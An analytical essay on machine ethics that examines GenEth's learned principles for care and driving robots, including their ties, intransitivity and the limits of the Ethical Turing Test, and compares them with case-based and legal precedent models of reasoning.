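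The final medication principle has the same fault, because a profile of four zeros meets clause 4. This matters because the principle can also produce ties between actions that aren't equally good. Suppose a patient says she doesn't mind whether she has a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. Notifying the overseer has the profile (0, 2, 0, 0), so there is a reason for it and none against. Clause 4 supports notifying, but it also supports doing nothing, because it allows a loss of up to 3 on benefit.

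*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of principle and addresses this case. If each action satisfies a clause for preferring it to the other, neither is ethically preferable, and the principle gives no justification for choosing between them. On that reading, the robot may let the patient go without her medicine, and the car may hit the cyclist.

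With symmetrical scores there are 135 possible profiles. In 51 of them the medication principle supports both actions, so it does not decide between them. In 30 of those 51, one action does better on harm and the other on interaction. For example, a withdrawn patient might be talking to the robot for the first time in weeks, but he will come to harm unless the robot stops talking to notify the overseer. Clause 1 supports notifying the overseer, and clause 2 supports continuing the conversation.

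If the user enters this case with notifying as the preferred action, GenEth has to learn the principle again. It could fit the new verdict by adding a minimum of −1 on harm to clause 2, which would reduce the number of open profiles from 51 to 27. A single well-chosen case can therefore close many profiles, and GenEth's prompts for new combinations of duties give the user a good chance of finding one.

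### The principle is not transitive

A robot with more than two options can sort them from best to worst only if its principle is transitive, as Anderson and Anderson say it is. Transitivity means that if *A* ranks at least as high as *B*, and *B* at least as high as *C*, then *A* ranks at least as high as *C*.

The final medication principle is a counterexample. Suppose three actions have these degrees on harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction:

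*A* = (0, −1, −1, 0), *B* = (−1, 2, 0, 0) and *C* = (1, −1, 1, 0).

| Comparison | Differentials | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|
| *A* over *B* | (1, −3, −1, 0) | 1 and 4 |
| *B* over *A* | (−1, 3, 1, 0) | 3 and 4 |
| *B* over *C* | (−2, 3, −1, 0) | 3 |
| *C* over *B* | (2, −3, 1, 0) | 1 and 4 |
| *A* over *C* | (−1, 0, −2, 0) | None |
| *C* over *A* | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 1 and 4 |

*A* ties with *B* and *B* ties with *C*, but *C* is preferable to *A*. The relation "ranks at least as high as" is therefore not transitive, and the robot cannot sort the three actions into groups of equally good ones.

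In fact *C* is plainly better than *A*, since it does better on harm and autonomy and equally well on the other two duties. A robot could still choose *A*. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe an eldercare robot that uses a principle to sort six actions, such as charging its battery or reminding a patient, and then performs the first one on the list. If a sorting routine receives our three actions in the order *A*, *B*, *C* and compares only neighbours, it will find nothing to correct and leave *A* at the top. (That robot has seven duties and a principle of its own, so this example doesn't show that it makes such mistakes.)

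Awad and colleagues' definition of a solution avoids this error. An action is a solution if no other action is strictly preferable to it. One action is strictly preferable to another if it meets a clause against the other and the other meets none against it. Here, *B* and *C* are solutions and *A* is not. The robot has to compare every pair of actions, but six actions require only 15 comparisons.

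There might be no solution if strict preferences ran in a circle, as they can under some principles of this form. The medication principle can't produce such a circle within its published ranges. An action is strictly preferable only if it does no worse on harm or interaction, so those two duties would have to stay the same all the way around a circle. Each step would then have to raise benefit by 4 or autonomy by 2. A step that doesn't raise benefit by 4 can lower it by at most 2, so it takes at least two such steps to undo each rise of 4. Together, those steps raise autonomy by at least 4, while the step that raises benefit can lower autonomy by only 2, so autonomy never returns to where it started.

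When Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming in 2006, they listed as an open question whether the relations between duties are transitive. Leaving the question open was the better position, and anyone who wants a robot to sort its actions should check whether the particular principle it uses is transitive.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test to find out whether ethicists agree with GenEth's answers. An ethicist and the program answer the same questions about what to do in a dilemma, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, by contrast, a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

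The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. Five ethicists, including the project's own, took the test.

| | Answers in agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five ethicists | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| Project ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Four other ethicists | 95 of 112 | 85% |

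We should rely on the last row, because the project ethicist helped to supply the verdicts that GenEth learned from. The other four disagreed with the program on three, three, four and seven of the 28 questions. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the remaining 11. The most contested domain was the refusal of treatment, where Anderson and Anderson think people are less likely to let a machine decide.

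On the training questions, the test mostly measures whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts. That matters because the approach depends on consensus, but a program that had memorised the training cases would have done just as well. Only about 11 questions, with 44 answers from the four outside ethicists, tested whether the principle extends to new cases. The overall agreement of 85% is compatible with agreement on those answers anywhere from 61% (27 of 44), if all 17 disagreements fell on new questions, to 100%, if none did.

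A crude rule of always notifying the overseer or taking control of the car matches seven of the ten published verdicts on medication and driving. GenEth fits all ten, but because most of the cases favour intervening, any program that tends to intervene will look good on this test.

In the test, ethicists chose between actions and did not assess GenEth's reasons. An ethicist who thinks a silent patient may be ill would have agreed with GenEth that the robot should notify someone, even if he rejected the clause about interaction. The test can therefore support GenEth's verdicts without supporting its principle. If every question offered only two actions, the test also couldn't have revealed the failure of transitivity, which takes at least three actions to appear.

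Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the relevant features clearer. This would help if an ethicist had misread a case. But it could also steer ethicists toward those features, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the list of features is complete. The user especially needs to hear from ethicists who disagree because of something the description omits.

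The test is best treated as a historical result about four small principles. Anderson and Anderson reported the same figures again in 2015, and the 2018 journal version of the GenEth paper still relied on the Ethical Turing Test. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, lists later work up to 2022 on explanation, public opinion and computational ethics, but does not list a repeat of the test. A more informative version would use only new cases, written by people who had not seen the principle, and would collect ethicists' reasons as well as their verdicts.

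### Signs that another contradiction is due

When a principle gives the wrong answer in a new case, the user should first have GenEth relearn the principle with that case included. This is enough in the example of the withdrawn patient, because the new verdict conflicts with a clause of the principle but not with any earlier verdict.

Suppose instead that the robot brings medicine for slight discomfort to a sleeping patient, who doesn't respond, and the user thinks the robot should let him sleep. If she scores the case the same way as Case 4, where the silent patient seemed to be awake, relearning won't help, because the two verdicts contradict each other. She can confirm this by running the test for contradictions on the new case and the training case behind the clause that gave the wrong answer.

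Some contradictions show up earlier. One sign is that ethicists agree on a verdict but give a reason that isn't on the list of features, as when someone would notify the overseer in Case 4 because the patient might be ill. Another is that a user wants to give two cases different scores but finds that only one score fits both. Disagreements in a test can also indicate a missing feature, particularly if several ethicists object to the same answer for the same reason.

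Another sign is what the robot can detect. The eldercare robot that Liao and colleagues describe represents its surroundings with ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the patient has refused medication or ignored a warning. A decision tree then turns these into degrees for each duty. Two situations with the same perceptions always receive the same degrees, so the robot cannot tell a firm refusal from a hesitant one, even if the ethicist's scale has separate values for them. If ethicists would treat such situations differently, adding a feature or widening a range in GenEth will not change what the robot does unless it also gets a new perception, such as whether the patient is asleep.

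## How case-based reasoning handles conflicting cases

With case-based reasoning, a care robot can use ethicists' verdicts without learning a principle from them. It stores the cases and, when a new patient refuses his medicine, looks for the most similar earlier patient and treats the new one the same way. Courts that follow precedent reason similarly.

In case-based reasoning, we retrieve earlier cases that resemble the new one, compare them with it, distinguish any that differ in a relevant respect, and decide the new case in line with the rest. We then add the new case to the collection. Two earlier cases conflict when both resemble the new one but have opposite verdicts.

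### Casuistry

In ethics, reasoning from cases is called casuistry. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), after working in the 1970s with a US national commission on research involving human subjects. The commissioners often agreed about whether a kind of experiment was acceptable but disagreed about why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain of a verdict on a case than of any principle that supports it.

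A casuist starts from paradigm cases, where the verdict is obvious, and works outwards to cases that resemble them less and less. Jonsen and Toulmin's history of usury shows what casuists did when verdicts conflicted. The medieval Church condemned charging for a loan, and the paradigm case was a lender who profits from a neighbour in need. But a merchant who lent money he would otherwise have used in his business lost something by lending it, and it seemed fair for the borrower to make up the loss. Casuists kept both verdicts by adding what the Andersons would call a feature, which distinguished a charge for the use of money from compensation for a loss.

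Blaise Pascal gave casuistry its bad name in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), which mocked Jesuit casuists for finding distinctions that would excuse almost anything. He could have made the same criticism of the nurse who wanted the robot to report rude patients. Neither casuists nor GenEth have a mechanical way to rule out such excuses.

### Programs that compare moral cases

Bruce McLaren built two programs in the spirit of traditional casuistry, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, and neither gives a verdict. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes the first, which compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one dilemma, a radio salesman called Bruce will earn a large commission if he doesn't tell his brother Mark that the expensive model Mark wants often breaks down. In another, a lawyer called Felicia realises that her opponent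 has missed a precedent that would damage her case. Both would gain by saying nothing, but the rules of Felicia's profession require her to speak, while Bruce would be letting down a brother who trusts him.

Truth-Teller outputs a short text listing ethical and practical similarities and differences of this sort. Five professional ethicists graded 20 of its comparisons on a scale from 0 to 10. The average for reasonableness was a little over 6, against about 8 for two comparisons by graduate students. This is a respectable result, but it measures something different from the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, because McLaren's ethicists graded an account of the reasons and the Andersons' ethicists only chose between actions.

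SIROCCO takes a single dilemma in engineering ethics and retrieves earlier cases and provisions of a professional code that may bear on it. Its cases come from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which publishes its opinions and cites the provisions it relies on. The program uses how the board tied abstract provisions to particular facts. For example, a duty to protect public safety means little by itself, but the board's opinions show which facts have triggered it. McLaren tested SIROCCO on 58 cases by comparing what it retrieved with what the board had cited. It did significantly better than a program that searched the text, but still missed many provisions.

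These programs leave the verdict to a person, so contradictions can't arise in them as they can among GenEth's cases. If SIROCCO retrieves two opinions that seem to conflict, an engineer reads both and decides which is closer to the new case.

Marcello Guarini's neural network, described in 2006, does give verdicts. It takes a case of killing someone or letting someone die, with a motive and consequences, and classifies it as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Anderson and Anderson place it on the casuist side because it learns from classified cases without any stated principle. Guarini trained it on some cases and tested it on others to find out whether a system could judge new cases morally without using principles, as particularists think people do.

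Guarini found that a neural network could, to some extent, classify moral cases without being given principles, but he was less optimistic about correcting verdicts this way. People often revise a verdict after noticing that two cases with opposite verdicts differ in only one feature. Guarini built a second network to detect such pairs. Detecting a pair doesn't establish whether the feature justifies the difference in verdicts, and he argued that particularists underestimate the role of principles at this step. His pairs resemble GenEth's contradictions, except that they already contain a difference for the user to examine, while GenEth's user has to find one.

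### Factors, dimensions and precedents

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and law have studied conflicting cases more precisely than anyone working on machine ethics. They describe cases using factors, each of which favours one side of the dispute. The choice between yes-or-no factors and dimensions with degrees matches the Andersons' choice between adding a new feature and widening the range of an existing one, but in AI and law a programmer usually makes this choice before any cases conflict.

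HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley developed with Edwina Rissland in the 1980s, generates legal arguments about trade secrets. Given a new dispute, it cites a precedent for one side, responds for the other side by distinguishing that precedent or offering a counterexample, and then replies for the first side. It can also create hypothetical cases by changing a real one along a dimension, for example by increasing the number of outsiders who learned the secret. We did much the same by hand when we increased the benefit of a medicine to see whether the verdict changed.

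The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) uses two precedents from this line of work, *Yokana* and *American Precision*. In both, a former employee took the plaintiff's information to the defendant, and a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. The plaintiff lost in *Yokana*, where it had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and won in *American Precision*, where it had not and the defendant knew the information was confidential. The opposite outcomes don't conflict, because the winning plaintiff had an extra factor in its favour and one fewer against it.

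CATO, a later program by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, teaches law students to argue in this way. It groups 26 factors, each either present or absent, under broader concerns, which lets a student play down a distinction between cases. Suppose one company made its staff sign confidentiality agreements and another locked its laboratory. These are different factors, but both are evidence that the company tried to keep its secret, so the difference may not matter. GenEth has no equivalent grouping, so once a user adds interaction as a feature, nothing in the program indicates that it might be another sign of possible harm.

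A long list of factors also makes precedents easy to avoid. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that 26 factors allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, descriptions, so a lawyer can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes a precedent. It proposes applying precedents to smaller questions, such as whether the company took measures to protect its secret. Each question involves only a few factors, so fewer than 150 precedents would settle all of them. A GenEth user who keeps adding features faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since each new feature is another possible difference between two cases whose verdicts would otherwise contradict each other.

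### When a precedent binds

The philosopher John Horty gave two precise accounts of when a precedent settles a new case. In his result model, a precedent for the plaintiff binds a later court if the new case contains every factor that favoured the plaintiff in the precedent and no factor for the defendant that the precedent lacked. The new plaintiff's case is then at least as strong, so she must win too. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. A set of decided cases, called a case base, is inconsistent if one of its decisions breaks this rule.

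The reason model also uses the court's reason for its decision. Lawyers call this reason the *ratio decidendi*, and *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025) notes that it generally binds lower courts and later judgments. Suppose the robot notifies the overseer about a patient who refuses his medicine, will come to harm and is alone at night, and the user gives the harm as the reason. This decision implies that harm outweighs a refusal. A second patient also refuses and will come to harm, but her daughter is with her. The result model leaves the user free to decide either way, since one factor for notifying is missing. The reason model requires notifying unless the second case contains a new reason against it.

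*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) formally defines when cases conflict. Each decision implies that the reason for it ranks above the reasons on the other side. The case base is inconsistent if its decisions imply both that one reason ranks above another and that it ranks below it. A new decision respects the precedents exactly when adding it keeps the case base consistent.

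Both models originally used factors. In 2019, Horty extended them to dimensions, using what he called magnitude factors, such as "the benefit is at least this large". Unexpectedly, the two models then coincided. Both sides can cite a degree, because a benefit of 2 is a reason to notify but is also less than a benefit of 4. If a later case is weaker than the precedent on any dimension, the side that lost the precedent can cite that weakness as a reason the earlier decision did not outweigh. The precedent therefore binds only when the new case is at least as strong on every dimension, which is the a fortiori rule again. Horty then explored ways to keep the models distinct.

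### Whether the two tests find the same conflicts

GenEth's duties all have degrees, so the a fortiori rule is the natural one to compare with the contradiction test. That test checks for two profiles that add up to zero or less in every place. The rule and the test agree whenever the verdicts favour different actions.

For each case, let *n* be the list we get by subtracting the degrees for leaving the patient alone from those for notifying. Suppose we decide to notify in case *a* and to leave the patient alone in case *b*. The a fortiori rule finds a conflict if *b* was at least as strong a case for notifying as *a*:

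*n*ᵦ ≥ *n*ₐ in every place.

GenEth subtracts the other action's values from the preferred action's, so the profiles are *n*ₐ and −*n*ᵦ. Every entry in their sum, *n*ₐ − *n*ᵦ, is zero or less exactly when the same condition holds.

Under both tests, Case 2 of the original medication cases therefore conflicts with Cases 3 and 4, and also with the case of the patient who refused a barely noticeable benefit.

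GenEth and the a fortiori rule can disagree about whether two cases conflict when the verdicts favour the same action. Suppose a patient asks the robot to fetch the overseer, although the visit will interrupt his rest and make him slightly less comfortable. The user thinks the robot should do as the patient asks. Notifying the overseer does worse on benefit and better on autonomy, so the profile is (0, −2, 2). The robot should also notify the overseer in Case 4, which has the profile (0, 2, −2) as the user first scored it. The two profiles add up to zero, and GenEth reports a contradiction because autonomy outweighs benefit in the first case but not in Case 4, where the order is reversed. Under the a fortiori rule, the cases don't conflict, since the robot notifies the overseer in both.

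The rule also accepts some single verdicts that GenEth would reject. A plaintiff could win with every factor against her, and the case base would still be consistent as long as no plaintiff with a stronger case had lost. GenEth's plausibility check would reject that verdict because the description contains no reason for it.

Both differences come from how GenEth treats the two actions. Its principle depends only on the duties, so it makes no difference which action is called "notify". We can give a precedent system the same property by adding a copy of every case with the two actions and the verdict swapped. The a fortiori rule then finds exactly the conflicts that GenEth's test finds. Courts would reject this step because the plaintiff and the defendant are not interchangeable. A plaintiff has to prove her case, so the defendant wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

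A legal case base can also include the setting as a factor, so a funeral can count against telling the joke. In GenEth's profiles, subtraction removed the funeral because both remarks were for the same occasion.

### How much four cases settle

If the a fortiori rule and GenEth agree on most conflicts, we can ask how much a principle adds to the cases it was derived from. The table shows how many profiles each method decides from the same four verdicts. The first column covers MedEthEx, the program about refusals of treatment, and the second covers the repaired medication cases.

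| Method | Refusals of treatment (18 profiles) | Medication reminders (135 profiles) |
|---|---|---|
| A fortiori rule | 16 | 43 |
| A fortiori rule with mirror images | 16 | 68 |
| Learned principle | 18 | 84 |

For MedEthEx, precedent alone settles every profile except the two that the four verdicts left open. Anderson and colleagues recognised part of this in 2006, when they described one clause of the principle as a "commonsense inference" from its training case and said that another clause reached further and was somewhat speculative.

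The learned principle makes a bigger difference for medication reminders. It decides 84 profiles, and 68 of these follow from the four verdicts if we assume that only the duties matter. The other 16 are guesses that depend on how GenEth searches for clauses. A precedent system would leave those 16 undecided and refer them to a person.

### The silent patient, decided both ways

Suppose a precedent system has only the original three duties and already contains Case 2, in which a patient refuses a small benefit. When it meets Case 4, in which the patient does not respond to the robot, the system finds a perfect match and leaves her alone. It reports no problem, because nobody has yet given the opposite verdict.

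The user now says the robot should have notified someone. She could follow the precedent anyway, which would be a mistake if the patient is ill. She could record the new verdict and accept an inconsistent case base. Or she could distinguish the cases, but the program lets her do this only with a factor on its list, and harm, benefit and autonomy are the same in both cases.

A designer in the tradition of HYPO or CATO would have tried to prevent this by listing many factors at the start, probably including "the patient did not respond". That factor would distinguish the silent patient from Case 2, so the precedent wouldn't bind and the user could decide to notify without conflict.

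In GenEth, the user adds the new factor, interaction, only when the contradiction appears. Anderson and Anderson have her score both cases on it, so Case 2 also gets a new description. In a precedent system, distinguishing a new case from an earlier one usually leaves the earlier case as it was but limits where it applies.

The methods also differ in what determines which other cases the new verdict covers. In the reason model, the user has to give her reason. If she says the robot should notify because the patient didn't respond, the decision also covers the silent patient with the vitamin tablet, who loses nothing by missing a dose. If her reason also includes the patient losing a small benefit, the vitamin case remains undecided. In GenEth, the user gives no reason, and the search produced a clause under which an advantage on interaction is enough, whatever else is at stake.

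That clause gives the wrong answer for the patient who ignores the robot because she is absorbed in a novel. A user of the reason model could distinguish her case by pointing out that she is obviously well, provided this was on the list of factors. GenEth's user would have to notice the mistake, enter her case and repair the description again.

### Living with an inconsistent case base

Courts can't reopen every old decision whenever two of them conflict, so models of legal reasoning need a way to decide new cases from conflicting precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an invented example. The plaintiff wins one trade-secret dispute and loses another in which the factors favour the plaintiff more strongly. In a third dispute, the factors favour the plaintiff more strongly than in the first but less strongly than in the second, so the first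 precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and the second requires one for the defendant.

One response is to rank the precedents. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the hierarchy of courts and the dates of decisions to a formal model of precedent. A later decision can overrule an earlier one if the court has the authority to do so. A decision is *per incuriam* if the court overlooked a precedent it should have followed. In this model, neither an overruled decision nor one made *per incuriam* binds later courts.

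Overruling is the legal counterpart of changing a verdict in GenEth, but a court can overrule a decision because of its own rank, while a GenEth user is supposed to change a verdict because it was mistaken. Ethicists have no higher court to settle their conflicts, and a verdict is not better because it is more recent. The idea of a decision *per incuriam*, one made in ignorance of a relevant authority, transfers more easily. If a user gave a verdict after forgetting a case she had already judged, she has good reason to reconsider that verdict.

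Ilaria Canavotto has studied how to reason from precedents that conflict and that nobody has ranked. Horty's reason model assumes that the case base is consistent from the start, which real case bases rarely are. Horty sketched a more general version, and Canavotto worked out its consequences. In that version, the case base may already contain conflicts, and a new decision only has to avoid adding another.

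Before the user widened the range for benefit, Cases 2 and 3 had the same description, with a benefit in favour of notifying and a refusal against it, but opposite verdicts. If another patient fits this description exactly, the robot may either notify or leave him alone, because the precedents already conflict. If the next patient refuses a medicine that would both benefit her and prevent harm, however, the robot must notify. Leaving her alone would rank the refusal above benefit and harm prevention together, which no earlier decision did. This would create a new conflict with Case 3, where benefit alone outweighed a refusal, whereas notifying would create none.

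Canavotto showed that such a model can derive consistent obligations even from inconsistent case bases. The example suggests that this is possible because a conflict between two cases needn't affect every other case. The original three duties allow 27 possible profiles. Applied to Cases 2 and 3, the a fortiori rule gives conflicting answers for only one profile and a clear answer for ten others.

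GenEth has no such tolerance, so its user has to resolve each contradiction before getting a principle. This is an advantage while the ethicists can still explain what they meant, because a contradiction often indicates that the description left something out. People could use a tolerant system for years without discovering that considerable and slight benefits deserve different treatment. But if the verdicts come from old records and the people who gave them have left, a user forced to repair the description may invent a distinction.

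### What distillation gains and loses

In 2014, Anderson and Anderson wrote that case-based reasoning "would not produce the distillation we are seeking", meaning an exact account of which features are ethically relevant and how they relate to one another. They also argued that a robot has too many possible actions for anyone to define its preferences by listing instances, so it needs rules.

The argument about lists is weaker than it looks because a precedent system doesn't need an entry for every situation. The a fortiori rule extends each verdict to all cases that support it more strongly. In MedEthEx, four cases were enough to cover 16 of the 18 profiles.

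The argument for distilling cases into a principle is better. A doctor can read MedEthEx's principle in a few seconds and disagree with it, for example by asking whether any harm at all is enough to justify challenging a refusal that isn't fully autonomous. With only the four cases, she would have to work out the pattern before she could question it. A principle also lets us find mistakes that no stored case reveals, such as the driving clause that would let a car swerve into a cyclist to avoid scraping a van.

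A casuist can reply that distillation throws away details we may need later. In Case 4, for example, the silent patient had the same numerical profile as the patient who refused, so nobody could have told from the profiles that one of them had said nothing. The user found the missing feature because she still had the story. If the Andersons had kept only the distilled version, they could not have repaired it.

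This seems right, but it is an objection to every program in this field, including those that reason from cases. HYPO compares disputes by its list of dimensions, and Truth-Teller compares dilemmas by labelled reasons and relationships. Neither can take into account that a patient is reading a novel unless someone has given it a way to represent that fact. A person who reads the whole story has the advantage the casuist describes, and a program can gain that advantage only by showing the story to a person.

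When cases are left undistilled, nobody has to say which similarities matter, so two judges can cite different precedents for opposite verdicts without discovering what they disagree about. Scoring the cases for GenEth would help them find out.

### Keeping the cases alongside the principle

In 2015, the Andersons proposed what they call a case-supported principle-based paradigm. The robot uses a principle to choose its action, and the cases behind each clause of the principle remain available to justify the choice. The Andersons describe this as justification by analogy. GenEth had already linked each clause to its cases in 2013 and could display every case that satisfied a given clause.

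Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, an earlier account of the paradigm, mention that the cases can also be used to verify the robot's behaviour, trace a principle to its origin and work out who is responsible for an action. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, implement the paradigm in a simulated robot and a real one.

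This is still very different from casuistry. If someone deleted the stored cases after GenEth had learned its principle, the robot would act exactly as before, whereas HYPO would have no cases from which to construct arguments. In the Andersons' paradigm, the robot uses the principle to reach a decision, and the analogy explains that decision afterwards.

The explanation can still expose a bad decision. Suppose the robot calls a nurse to a patient who is reading a novel. If the robot gives only the clause that notifying does better on interaction, the nurse has little information with which to judge the decision. If it also cites Case 4, she can see that the earlier patient may have been unable to answer, while this one is turning pages. She has then distinguished the precedent, as a casuist would, and can enter the patient with the novel as a new case.

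### When each method suits the task

A principle suits a robot that has to act immediately, meets the same few kinds of dilemma every day, and has ethicists who can still answer questions about their verdicts. The medication reminder robot fits this description, although a person needs to check the guesses in its principle.

Reasoning from cases suits a committee whose cases are rare and varied, especially if its members agree on verdicts but not on reasons. The engineering board that supplied SIROCCO's cases is such a committee. It has time to read earlier opinions in full and publishes an argument with each verdict, so a principle learned from a few profiles would help it very little.

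When an institution has inherited thousands of decisions from people it can no longer consult, legal models that tolerate conflicting cases are the most realistic choice. They can give clear answers where the record allows it and identify the cases that the record leaves unsettled.

A care home could also combine the two methods. The robot could act on its own only when the a fortiori rule settles the matter, and otherwise use the principle to suggest an answer for a nurse to confirm. With four precedents, the nurse would have to confirm answers for 92 of the 135 profiles, which is too many if they all come up often. But each confirmed answer becomes a precedent that also settles stronger cases, so the number would fall quickly if the home began with its patients' most common situations.
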